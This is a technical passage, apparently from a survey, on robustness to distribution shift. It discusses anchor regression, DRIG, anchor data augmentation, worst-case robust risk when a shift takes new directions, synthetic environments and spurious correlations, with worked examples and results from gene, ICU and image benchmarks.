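One of Shen and colleagues' examples has an input X with variance 1 in the reference environment, and Y = 2X + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with X. In a second environment, an outside influence with mean 0.5 and variance 1 acts on X. Most of the difference between the environments is thus in the variance. Suppose that the test data contain an influence whose average square is ten times as large. Working through the formulas with equal weights gives these results:

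| Method | Coefficient | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on pooled data | 2.31 | 1.97 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 1.51 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 1.08 |
| Causal coefficient | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With two environments, DRIG can also protect against shifts in all directions if every variable varies more in the second environment, whereas anchor regression protects against shifts in at most two.

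Shen and colleagues also tested DRIG on measurements of ten genes in human cells. They trained it on 11,485 undisturbed cells and on ten environments, each with one of those genes experimentally disturbed. The test environments came from disturbing other genes, which the model couldn't observe. To test large shifts, they kept only the 50 test environments where least squares on the undisturbed cells did worst. DRIG had a lower worst-case error than anchor regression, and its results changed little once γ exceeded 5.

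The second test was to predict the heart rates of intensive-care patients. The training data came from 784 patients in four US regions and the test data from 67 patients at a Boston hospital. DRIG improved on pooled least squares even though the data violated its assumption of a reference environment. Anchor regression did not improve on pooled least squares. The DRIG result is encouraging, but 67 patients at one hospital are weak evidence about hospitals in general.

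### Anchor Data Augmentation

Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz (2023), in *Anchor Data Augmentation*, turned anchor regression into an augmentation for neural networks that predict numbers. Anchor Data Augmentation (ADA) doesn't need environment labels. It sorts the training examples into clusters of similar examples and uses the clusters as the anchor. For an example (x, y) in a cluster whose average is (x̄, ȳ), the new example is

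x′ = x̄ + (x − x̄)/√γ

y′ = ȳ + (y − ȳ)/√γ

With γ = 4, the example moves halfway to the centre of its cluster, and with γ = 1/4 it moves to twice its original distance from the centre. Unlike DSU and similar methods, ADA moves the label along with the input. It draws γ at random between 1/α and α, where the user chooses α.

Anchor regression with γ above 1 is equivalent to moving the environments' averages further apart while keeping the variation within each environment the same. ADA divides the result by √γ, so each environment's cluster of examples stays where it is and the variation within it shrinks. Dividing x and y by the same number doesn't change a linear model's best coefficients. But the difference matters for unforeseen shifts if the model is a neural network, because it can behave quite differently in regions without training examples, and ADA creates no clusters there. Schneider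 and colleagues rescale the examples because the original formulas would distort a nonlinear relation between x and y.

Drawing γ at random also weakens the protection. In a linear model with fixed clusters, minimizing the average loss over all draws is equivalent to anchor regression with a single γ of 1/E[1/γ]. For uniform draws, this value is only about 1.08 when α = 2 and 2.15 when α = 10.

Schneider and colleagues tested ADA on four datasets with a distribution shift, with three runs on each. Three of the datasets have test domains that were absent from training. The fourth, a set of altered clothing images, has the same kinds of images in training and testing but in different proportions. They compared ADA with ordinary training and with C-Mixup, which blends pairs of examples with similar labels. The scores are average errors, except for drug binding, where the score is a correlation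 and higher is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | C-Mixup | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered clothing images (RCF-MNIST) | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.175 |
| Crime rates, new US states | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.130 |
| Video-game skill, new leagues (SkillCraft) | 6.147 | 6.216 | 5.301 |
| Drug binding, new years | 0.483 | 0.474 | 0.493 |

ADA's only large gain is on SkillCraft, where average error fell by 14% and worst-domain error by 13%. Even there, C-Mixup's original paper reported a slightly lower average error than ADA's, 5.201, though Schneider and colleagues couldn't reproduce C-Mixup's figure. They write that they found no case where ADA hurt performance, but its error on the clothing images was about 7% higher than with ordinary training.

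ADA also reduced the error by 14% on a dataset of aerofoil noise whose training and test data came from the same distribution. At least some of its benefit is therefore unrelated to distribution shift, much as SFA's gains on digits seemed to come from general regularization.

### Choosing γ for real hospitals

The guarantee is useful only if γ is large enough for the shift that occurs. Bühlmann suggests choosing γ either by deciding in advance how much protection is desirable or by cross-validation, in which the developer leaves out one environment at a time and tests on it. Cross-validation can measure only how much the known environments differ from one another, and the next environment may differ more.

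This happened in the largest application of anchor regression so far, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025). Londschien, Burger and colleagues used data on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. They set aside three databases they considered especially unlike the rest, including one from a children's hospital in China. Cross-validation on the other six usually chose a γ between 1 and 4, which was too small for the three they had set aside.

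With the best γ for each target, the linear method reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, by about 1% to 3% on three of the databases. On some databases, a model trained only on local patients would need about twice as many of them to match the improved result. But a developer without target data couldn't identify the best γ.

Londschien and colleagues also found that when they made the standard regularization penalty on the coefficients ten times as large, the best γ fell to about a tenth of its value. They know of no explanation for this. Since input noise acts as such a penalty in a linear model, a developer who uses both noise and anchor regression would probably have to tune them together.

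The hospital data also violate the theorem's assumption that environments differ only in their shifts. Under that assumption, the largest errors should occur where the shift is largest. In practice, errors varied between databases by much more than anchor regression could change them, because some databases were harder to predict. The method still helped in many cases, even when Londschien and colleagues used patients' diagnosis codes as the anchor. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on the events that the model predicts.

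### From linear models to deep networks

Most of the exactness is lost for nonlinear models. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so controlling the slope in one place controls the slope for a shift of any size. For a nonlinear model that fits its training data, *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) shows that Gaussian input noise penalizes the model's gradient at each training point. This makes the model flat near the training data but does not limit its behavior farther away.

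Bühlmann combined the anchor loss with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and compared the result with ordinary random forests. In a simulation where Y depended partly on a linear function of the inputs, the median error improved by 12.5% under a moderate shift but roughly doubled under a strong one. A decision tree predicts a constant value beyond the range of its training data, so it can't follow a linear trend there, whatever loss it was trained with. When Bühlmann fitted a linear model first and used the forest only for what remained, the anchor version did 15% better than an ordinary forest under the same strong shift.

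The type of label is another obstacle, because Theorem 1 concerns squared error in predicting a number. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends the anchor penalty to ordered categories, such as grades of severity, and to measurements known only to lie within a range. The classes in PACS, such as dog, guitar and house, have no natural order, so this extension does not cover them either.

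Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, give what they believe is the first guarantee of this kind for nonlinear models, covering shifts up to a finite size. Their method first learns a representation of the inputs, then applies DRIG to it. The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- There is a true representation in which the variables and the label affect one another linearly.
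- The learned representation matches the true one, except for a linear transformation and a constant.
- New environments only add shifts within that representation.
- The relation between the representation and the raw inputs stays the same in every environment.

Sola and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and single-cell measurements. For photographs and sketches, the last assumption would require one fixed function to recover the same underlying variables from a style absent from the training data, which is close to assuming that the network already generalizes to new styles. DSU also changes the representation throughout training, adds noise at six layers and trains a classifier on unordered classes, so none of these theorems applies to it directly.

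## What happens when the shift takes a direction absent from training?

Anchor regression protects a model only against shifts in the directions in which the training environments differed. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, worked out the lowest worst-case error a linear model can achieve when a shift also takes a new direction. That error grows without limit as the shift gets larger, and once the shift exceeds a certain size, the safest linear model ignores the new direction entirely.

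### Models that agree on the training data

Kostin and colleagues use a linear model similar to the one behind anchor regression:

X = A + η

Y = Xᵀβ* + ξ

A is the shift, which differs between environments and is absent from one training environment. η is the ordinary variation in the inputs, and ξ is everything else that affects Y. η and ξ may be correlated, for instance because a hidden gene influences both X and Y. Unlike in anchor regression, a shift can't act directly on Y or on hidden variables.

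Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the activities of two genes and Y is the activity of a third. The training data contain undisturbed cells and cells in which an experiment shifted X₁ by an amount t. The average of X₁Y is higher in the second group by t²β₁, so dividing the difference by t² gives β₁, the true effect of X₁. But X₂ has the same distribution in both groups, so there is no difference from which to calculate β₂, the effect of X₂.

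The training data show that X₂ and Y are associated. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated in undisturbed cells, each with a variance of 1, and X₂ has a covariance of 0.5 with Y. Raising X₂ by one unit might raise Y by 0.5. Alternatively, X₂ might have no effect on Y, with a hidden gene raising both, or X₂ might lower Y while a hidden gene more than offsets the decrease. All three explanations give the same means, variances and covariances in training, but they lead to different predictions for a later experiment that raises X₂ by 2 units. The last two columns show the squared error that the shift adds for a model that gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.5 and for one that ignores X₂.

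| True effect of X₂ | Change in Y | Added error, coefficient 0.5 | Added error, coefficient 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 1 | 4 |
| +0.5 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 9 | 4 |

More cells of the same two kinds wouldn't help choose between the rows. The error under the new shift is only *partially identified*, which means the training data narrow it to a set of values but not a single one.

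### The worst-case robust risk

For anchor regression, the worst-case error over the robustness set can be computed from the training data. With new directions it can't, because it depends on the unknown part of β*. Kostin and colleagues therefore take a second worst case, over all the true parameters that fit the training data. They define the *worst-case robust risk* of a model with coefficients b as

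sup over possible true parameters of [ sup over the robustness set of E[(Y − Xᵀb)²] ]

This would be infinite if β₂ could be any number, so they assume β* has length at most C. Let β^S be the part of β* that the training data determine. The remaining part then has length at most C_ker = √(C² − |β^S|²). In the example, if β₁ is 1 and C is √2, then C_ker is 1, and β₂ lies between −1 and 1.

The test shifts can have a component in directions that varied in training, with a strength set by γ, and a component in new directions, with a strength set by γ′. Both strengths refer to the squared size of the shift. If M_seen describes the known directions and the columns of R are the new ones, Theorem 3.1 gives the worst-case robust risk as

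γ′ (C_ker + |Rᵀb|)² + γ (β^S − b)ᵀ M_seen (β^S − b) + R₀(b)

R₀(b) is the expected error on unshifted data. The middle term is the error added by shifts in known directions, which is zero if the model has the true coefficients in those directions. Without the first term, this is the same kind of objective as in anchor regression.

The first term is the penalty for new directions. In those directions, |Rᵀb| is the size of the model's coefficients and C_ker is the largest size the true coefficients could have. In the worst case, the two coefficient vectors point in opposite directions, so the distance between them is the sum of their sizes. With C_ker = 1, γ′ = 4 and a model coefficient of 0.5, the penalty is 4 × 1.5² = 9. With a model coefficient of zero, it is 4 × 1² = 4. A shift of 2 units has a squared size of 4, so these penalties are the largest values in the last two columns of the table.

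### When a model should ignore an input

No model can avoid the penalty of 4, because the true effect could be +1 or −1 and every coefficient is at least 1 away from one of those values. The best achievable error therefore grows in proportion to γ′, and doubling the distance of the shift quadruples the penalty. In a known direction, a model with the right coefficient can predict Y equally well however far X moves, which is why the causal coefficient had the same error at every shift in the anchor regression example.

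Ignoring X₂ raises the error in undisturbed cells by 0.5² = 0.25, because X₂ helps to predict Y there. The next table adds this increase to the penalty, measured from the error of least squares on undisturbed cells.

| γ′ | Least squares (coefficient 0.5) | Ignoring X₂ | Best coefficient | Error at the best coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
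| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best coefficient on X₂ reaches zero at γ′ = 0.5. Raising the coefficient from 0 to a small number b reduces the error on undisturbed cells by about b but adds about 2γ′b to the penalty, so from γ′ = 0.5 onwards, any use of X₂ increases the penalty more than it reduces the error. Kostin and colleagues also give a general threshold above which ignoring the new directions is always optimal. This threshold is conservative and equals 1 in this example.

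Anchor regression would also give X₂ a coefficient of 0.5, whatever its γ, because its objective doesn't penalize relying on an input that never shifted in training. When inputs are correlated, its coefficients in new directions can differ from those of least squares, but the objective still doesn't penalize using those directions. Kostin and colleagues show that anchor regression is optimal only in the limit of very small shifts in new directions. They simulated data with 15 inputs and training shifts in six directions, and chose the true parameters to be as unfavourable as the training data allowed. Every method's error rose linearly with γ′, but much faster for anchor regression and least squares than for the model that minimizes the worst-case robust risk.

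The user has to choose γ′ and C, but the training data contain no evidence about γ′ and little about C. The worst case may also be too pessimistic. If the true effect of X₂ is 0.5, as the association suggests, a model that ignores X₂ loses accuracy under every shift with no benefit.

### Predicting gene activity under new disturbances

Kostin and colleagues tested the idea on published measurements of single human cells. They selected 28 genes that were always active in undisturbed cells and predicted each one from the three genes most strongly associated with it. Each training set contained 10,691 undisturbed cells and 20 cells in which an experiment had suppressed one of the three input genes. With three choices of suppressed gene for each of the 28 predicted genes, there were 84 training sets.

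Every test cell had a suppressed input gene. Depending on the test, that gene was one of the two not suppressed in training in 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells. Kostin and colleagues also varied the strength of the shift by keeping only a share of the cells, from 10% to 90%, in which the suppressed gene's activity was closest to its undisturbed average.

The ranking of the methods depended on the share of new directions:

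- At 0%, anchor regression and DRIG, the related method that also uses differences in variance, had the lowest errors.
- At 33%, both already did worse than least squares, and the new method did better than all three.
- At 67% and 100%, the lead of the new method grew further. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shift got stronger, while the errors of anchor regression and DRIG rose considerably.

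In their conference slides, Kostin and colleagues plot the mean squared errors on an axis marked from 0.1 to 0.5, so the largest differences between methods are a few tenths.

Although anchor regression is designed for robustness, it can do worse than least squares once a third of the test cells come from a new direction. This may be because the three inputs are correlated. When anchor regression moves one coefficient towards its causal value, the coefficients on the other two inputs can grow to compensate, which makes prediction errors larger when those inputs shift.

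The experiment is weaker evidence for the exact formula. Kostin and colleagues set γ to 50 for all three robust methods and C_ker to 1. With a penalty that large, their method probably gives almost no weight to the two directions that did not shift in training. Ridge regression, or a regression on the suppressed gene alone, might do much the same, but they did not include either in their comparison. The 20 disturbed cells are also only 0.2% of each training set, so the methods had to estimate the direction of the training shift from very little data.

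### Noise in directions that never varied

Adding noise to the inputs is related to the penalty for new directions. Let a be a model's coefficient in one such direction. The penalty expands to

γ′ (C_ker + |a|)² = γ′ C_ker² + 2γ′ C_ker |a| + γ′ a²

Noise of variance γ′ in that direction, with the label held fixed, adds only the last term. It is therefore the right precaution if C_ker is zero, meaning that moving the input in the new direction leaves the label unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for a change from photographs to sketches, but not for X₂ in the gene example.

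The noise would help even in this case. With γ′ = 4, it would shrink the coefficient of X₂ from 0.5 to 0.1, and the worst-case error in the table would be 5.00, compared with 9.00 for least squares and 4.25 for the best model. But the noise has to be in the new direction, which cannot be identified from the training spread.

Noise with a full covariance, as in CSU or the class-specific part of SFA-A, never leaves the *span* of the examples used to estimate it, meaning the set of directions that combinations of their differences can reach. Let d_b be the difference between example b and the average of B examples. The variance of the noise in a direction v of length 1 is

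vᵀΣv = (1/B) Σ (v · d_b)²

If none of the examples differs from the average along v, every term is zero, so the noise along v is also zero, and multiplying it by ten doesn't change that. Later batches can produce noise in directions that a small batch missed, but if the whole training set is constant along v, no batch can produce noise along v.

DSU's independent noise can produce shifts outside the span of those seen in training. Suppose that two channels have equal means in every training image and that each mean has a training spread of 0.2. The difference between the means is always zero in training, but DSU creates differences with a standard deviation of about 0.28. This prepares the network for images in which the two means differ. But the 0.28 comes from how far the means move together in training, which can't be used to predict how much they might differ in sketches, where the difference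 could be 0.01 or 3.

DSU doesn't reach every direction either. Suppose the channel for thin strokes on blank paper, from the earlier example, is exactly zero for every training image. DSU then adds no noise to it. The gradient for each weight that multiplies this channel is also zero, so the loss never changes those weights. Two networks that differ only in these weights will agree on every training image but may disagree on a sketch, like two models with different values of β₂. *Weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would gradually bring these weights towards zero. This is close to what Kostin and colleagues recommend for large shifts.

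The comparison is limited because Theorem 3.1 concerns linear models with squared error and fixed directions, whereas a deep network changes its representation as it trains. A pretrained network has also learned from far more than the current training set, so its early layers may already respond usefully to strokes that the photographs, paintings and cartoons lack. Kostin and colleagues expect their results to extend to shifts in a learned representation, but they have not proved it.

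### Environments made by reweighting

A developer with too few environments could try to manufacture more. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, do this with a single training distribution and no environment labels. They assume that the label follows

Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ is the causal prediction function and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). The typical squared error of g₀ is then the same whether its prediction is high or low. Other prediction functions may lack this property, which gives a way to tell them apart.

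The method creates its environments by reweighting the training examples according to the model's own predictions. One environment might contain only the examples with the lowest 10% of predictions, another the lowest 20%, and so on. The method penalizes the model if its average error differs between these environments. Suppose a model's four predictions, ordered from lowest to highest, have squared errors of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, which average 1. At each prediction, the method adds up the deviations from this average up to that point and divides by 4, which gives −0.125, −0.25, −0.125 and 0. The penalty is the average of their squares, about 0.023. If all four errors were 1, the penalty would be zero. Training minimizes the ordinary error plus λ times the penalty.

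Yang and colleagues prove that this total equals a worst-case error over reweightings of this kind, with a penalty for more extreme ones. Reweighting leaves P(Y | X) unchanged and can't produce an input that is absent from the training data, such as a sketch when all the training images are photographs. The method can, however, supply the missing coefficient. In the terms of Kostin and colleagues, it tries to determine the part of β* that no shift has revealed, and so to remove the uncertainty that C_ker measures.

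In their first simulation, X₁ causes Y and X₂ is a consequence of Y. The training data contain no change in how X₂ responds to Y, but the test data do. Yang and colleagues report these average squared errors over 20 runs:

| Method | No shift | Response reversed | Noise in X₂ tripled, response doubled | Response reversed and doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 2.86 | 9.17 | 8.93 | 13.86 |
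| Reweighting, λ = 10⁶ | 4.01 | 4.03 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

The reweighting method has almost the same error in all four cases because it has learned not to use X₂, which also makes its error 40% higher when nothing shifts. The method worked less well with a neural network and a nonlinear relation. The largest error over three shifts fell from 5.01 with ordinary training to 2.30 at the best penalty strength, while the true causal function would have an error of about 1.

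The method uses knowledge of how the label arises in place of observed variation. Besides the equation for Y, it requires that no function other than the causal one both passes the check and makes predictions correlated with ε. This condition cannot be tested on a single distribution. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, it fails whenever least squares and the causal function differ. The least-squares model then passes the check and has a lower error, so the method selects it at every λ. A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its means, variances and covariances, and these were the same for the different values of β₂. The method can succeed only when the data contain information beyond these quantities, which is why Yang and colleagues gave the noise in their first simulation two separate peaks.

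They also repeated Shen and colleagues' gene experiment with DRIG, varying the number of disturbed environments available for training. Each score is the worst error over the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random selections of training data.

| Disturbed training environments | Least squares | DRIG | Reweighting | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
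| 3 | 1.033 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 5 | 0.939 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.671 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Reweighting did better with no disturbed environments than DRIG did with three. DRIG overtook it at five, and reweighting hardly improved as more real environments became available. However, Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on the test environments, which a developer facing an unforeseen shift can't do. With no disturbed environments, the best λ was always the largest they tried, and they have no rule for choosing λ from the training data.

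### Learned transformations

A transformation such as a rotation creates new inputs. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) presents UAED, a method that learns how often to apply each transformation in a given family. Each transformation defines an environment. At every training step, the method adjusts the probabilities of the transformations, then the model.

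As written, the objective makes both adjustments reduce the same loss, so the method can lower that loss by favouring easy transformations. A penalty for moving far from the starting probabilities counteracts this. On Colored-MNIST, a set of digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 67.5%.

Matymov and colleagues' method made its largest gain on rotated digits. They compared it with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for a representation on which the same classifier is best in every environment. Standard IRM, trained on digits rotated by 0° and 90°, was 65.8% accurate at the worst of five test angles, while the adaptive version reached 94.2%. But the adaptive version could draw on all the rotations, and it ended up using them about equally often, so the comparison mainly shows that training on the test angles helps.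 Ordinary training with random rotations would be a more demanding baseline.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. On Colored-MNIST, the 72.3% was above the 66.8% for IRM with its standard environments and close to the 72.2% for IRM with two well-chosen, hand-picked environments. On Waterbirds, which places birds on misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 86.0% to 87.8% with a ResNet-50 and stayed at 78.0% with a ResNet-18.

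UAED thus depends on someone knowing which transformations might matter and which of them preserve the label. Matymov and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to specify the family of transformations. AugMix's fixed list requires the same knowledge, but UAED learns how often to use each transformation.

Their guarantee is limited in the same way. If the test environments occur in different proportions from those learned in training, the average error can rise by at most √(ρ/2), plus a term for the finite sample. Here ρ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose the method has learned to use five rotations equally often and the test contains only one of them. Then ρ = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and the bound on the rise in error rate is 0.90, which rules out almost nothing. If the test includes a transformation with zero learned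 probability, ρ is infinite and there is no bound.

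## What if the shift changes which features predict the label?

A shift can make a model fail without producing any unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that most dogs in a training set stand on grass and most cats lie on sofas. The background is then a spurious feature, and a classifier can do well in training by relying on it. If it is later tested on dogs on sofas and cats on lawns, it may get most of the pictures wrong, even though the training set included both animals and both backgrounds. Noise scaled to the training spread can make the classifier rely less on shape, on background or on both, but it doesn't indicate which of them will still predict the label after the shift.

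### Two features and one label

Let Y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, with the two equally common. The model sees two numbers, one for the animal's shape and one for the background:

X₁ = Y + n₁ (shape)

X₂ = Y + n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are independent noise with variances v₁ and v₂. The model predicts Y as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and the least-squares weights satisfy

(1 + v₁)w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + (1 + v₂)w₂ = 1

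Subtracting one equation from the other gives w₂/w₁ = v₁/v₂, so the cleaner feature gets more weight. The total variance of each feature is 1 + v, so augmentation noise of s spreads adds s²(1 + v) to its noise. The ratio becomes

w₂/w₁ = [v₁ + s²(1 + v₁)] / [v₂ + s²(1 + v₂)]

This formula doesn't depend on which feature will keep its relation to the label. The table shows what happens when the background reverses, so that X₂ = −Y + n₂. "Equal noise" has the same total variance as spread-scaled noise with s = 1, but divides that variance evenly between the features.

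| Noise in training | Shape noisier (v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0.25): w₂/w₁ | Accuracy after reversal | Shape cleaner (v₁ = 0.25, v₂ = 1): w₂/w₁ | Accuracy after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 9% | 0.25 | 91% |
| Spread-scaled | 2.0 | 24% | 0.50 | 76% |
| Equal | 1.4 | 37% | 0.71 | 63% |

On images like the training set, all six models are between 97% and 99% accurate, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the difference.

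When shape is the noisier feature relative to its signal, ordinary training gives the background four times as much weight as shape. Spread-scaled noise reduces this ratio, but not below 1.6, however large the noise is. Adding equal noise to both features works better, because spread-scaled noise adds more noise to shape, the feature the model should be using.

When shape is the cleaner feature, the model does best without any noise. The two cases are the same training data with the names of the features exchanged, so no method could distinguish them using those data alone. The class-specific part of SFA-A's noise doesn't help either, because it scales with v₁ and v₂ and so multiplies both by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged.

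Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove a related result for ridge regression in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In a linear model with standardized inputs, adding spread-scaled noise amounts to ridge regression. In their model, the label depends only on a reliable feature, and the spurious feature is correlated with that feature. Without a penalty, the regression on average doesn't rely on the spurious feature. Reliance increases as the penalty grows from zero, and under their conditions the penalty with the lowest error on familiar data lies in the range where reliance is still increasing. A developer who tunes the amount of noise on held-out training data would therefore end up with a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature.

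They illustrate the set-up with coloured digits. Suppose that the digit, coded as ±1, determines the label exactly, and that the colour has a correlation of 0.8 with the digit. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both features lowers the weight on the digit from 1 to 0.40 and raises the weight on the colour from 0 to 0.24. The colour gains weight because the noise makes the digit harder to read, and the colour supplies some of the lost information.

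Perturbations chosen to raise the loss can have a similar effect. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied linear regression with adversarial training, which alters each input in the most harmful way within a small limit. Training this way increased reliance on spurious features when the limit applied to the total size of the alteration. When the limit applied to each feature separately, reliance increased only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the other features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies exceptions to this trade-off when the perturbations are smaller.

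### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, distinguish new kinds of input from a changed relation to the label. Let z be a feature that doesn't determine the label, such as the background, with probability p(z) in training and q(z) in use. *Diversity shift* comes from values of z that occur in only one of the two:

D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|

*Correlation shift* comes from values that occur in both:

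D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|

For continuous features, the sums over z become integrals. Suppose that half the training images show grass and half show sofas, and that dogs make up 90% of the animals on grass and 10% of those on sofas. If these percentages swap in the new images, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If every new image shows snow instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. In both cases, the correct label for a dog is still "dog", whereas a concept shift changes the correct label itself.

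Neither number is available in advance for an unforeseen shift. Ye, Li and colleagues estimate both by training a network to tell training images from test images, so their method requires test images.

They compared 15 methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. Four, including PACS, were dominated by diversity shift, and three were dominated by correlation shift: coloured digits, faces (CelebA), and animals and vehicles in varied settings (NICO). No method consistently beat ordinary training on both groups. Three methods scored above it on diversity shift and below it on correlation shift, while group DRO and risk extrapolation, described below, did the reverse.

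SagNet is the closest method to DSU in that comparison, because it perturbs image style with operations like AdaIN. It scored +1 on diversity shift and −2 on correlation shift, where a method gains a point for each dataset on which its accuracy is above the error bar of ordinary training and loses one for each on which it is below. These scores are weak evidence that style perturbation fails under correlation shift. SagNet earned a point on PACS for a gain of 0.1 percentage points, because the error bar there rounds to zero. Its losses of 1.4 percentage points on CelebA and 2.3 on NICO are each only about one standard error.

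Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a much larger study, *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They tested 26 algorithms in more than 100,000 runs and found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others. Spurious correlations were the hardest shift they tested, and adding other shifts to them barely lowered accuracy further.

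Their set-up may explain part of the disagreement. In their training sets with spurious correlations, 1% of the examples contradict the correlation, so the data contain some evidence about which feature to trust. The correlation also disappears in their test sets, whereas it reverses in the coloured digits of *OoD-Bench*. Much of the benefit came from image augmentations such as AutoAugment, which the earlier comparison didn't include. With a pretrained ResNet-18, accuracy averaged over all shifts was 81.5% for ordinary training and 85.9% for AutoAugment. SagNet and L2D, which alter style inside or outside the network with AdaIN-like operations, gained less, reaching 81.6% and 82.6%. Neither study includes DSU or SFA, so SagNet and L2D are only stand-ins for them.

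Other recent results suggest that performance can improve on both kinds of shift together, though not with spread-scaled noise. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) presents a method built on a pretrained vision-language model. The method beat those in *OoD-Bench* by more than 20% on NICO and also did well on PACS. Pretraining probably explains much of the gain on NICO, because the *OoD-Bench* models started from random weights on that dataset.

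*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method handles both shifts, but the settings were chosen using data from the test domain. It also reports that CORAL, which aligns features between domains, fails on the correlation shift in coloured digits, and attributes this to CORAL ignoring the labels. DSU also ignores the labels when setting its noise. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still uses the distinction between the two kinds of shift for classification of shifts.

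Correlation shift can be hard to notice even after deployment. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that predict a model's accuracy on new data. On each of three datasets in which the mix of groups changes, at most one method's predictions had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the true accuracies, and for many methods the correlation was negative. On CelebA, models tend to label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, because most blond people in the training set are women.

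### Information that earlier layers discard

Noise can perturb only what a layer still represents. If the early layers of a trained network reduce each image to the colour of its background, a dog and a cat on the same lawn have the same representation, and random noise added afterwards can't separate them.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, express the cost of such losses exactly. They measure how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the best possible ones given the input, and split this error into two parts:

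I(Y; X | f(X)) + the error of the predictor that uses f(X)

The first term is the information about the label that the input X contains but the representation f(X) lacks. No later layer can reduce it. During training, however, noise at a later layer changes what the earlier layers learn, so it could lead them to keep the animal's shape. This can't happen in a frozen network, such as the CLIP model discussed earlier.

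Networks trained in the ordinary way often learn more about the reliable feature than their predictions suggest. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the last layer of such networks on data without the spurious correlation. The networks' features were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations. The networks had learned the reliable feature but had given it too little weight.

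Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, show when this remedy fails. In their linear model, training divides the weight between the reliable and the spurious feature, and the reliable one gets the share

α = η_spu² / (η_core² + η_spu²)

where η_core² and η_spu² are the noise variances associated with the reliable and spurious features. If these are 1 and 0.25, the reliable feature gets 20% of the weight, the same one-to-four split as in the dog-and-cat example. The learned representation mixes the two features in that proportion. Retraining the last layer can scale the reliable part up again, but it scales up the spurious part with it.

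When the reliable feature is cleaner, retraining brings the error within a factor of 1 + η_core²/η_spu² of the best possible value. With the variances swapped, that factor is 1.25. When the reliable feature was noisier, Ye, Zou and Zhang found that training could leave a pretrained network with worse features than it started with. They address this by freezing some of the pretrained features before training the rest, but retraining the last layer still requires data from the new environment.

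### When the spread collapses

The training spread can also become too small to be informative. Late in training, after a classifier gets nearly every training example right, the last-layer representations of each class can shrink towards that class's average, a pattern called *neural collapse*.

In the earlier SFA example, dogs average 0 on some feature, guitars average 4, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose further training shrinks this standard deviation to 0.05 but leaves the averages unchanged. The class-specific noise in SFA-A then also shrinks tenfold. If a sketch of a dog still has a value of 1, it is now 20 standard deviations from the dog average instead of two. The standard deviation now reflects how tightly the network has fitted its training examples, which may have little to do with how much future dogs will vary.

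Measuring the spread over all classes together doesn't solve the problem. In this example it stays near 2, but almost all of it now comes from the difference between dogs and guitars. With the seven classes of PACS, the class averages differ in at most six directions. After complete collapse, noise with the full covariance of the last layer would lie entirely in those six directions. It would include none of the differences between photographs and paintings, and a large enough step would turn one class into another.

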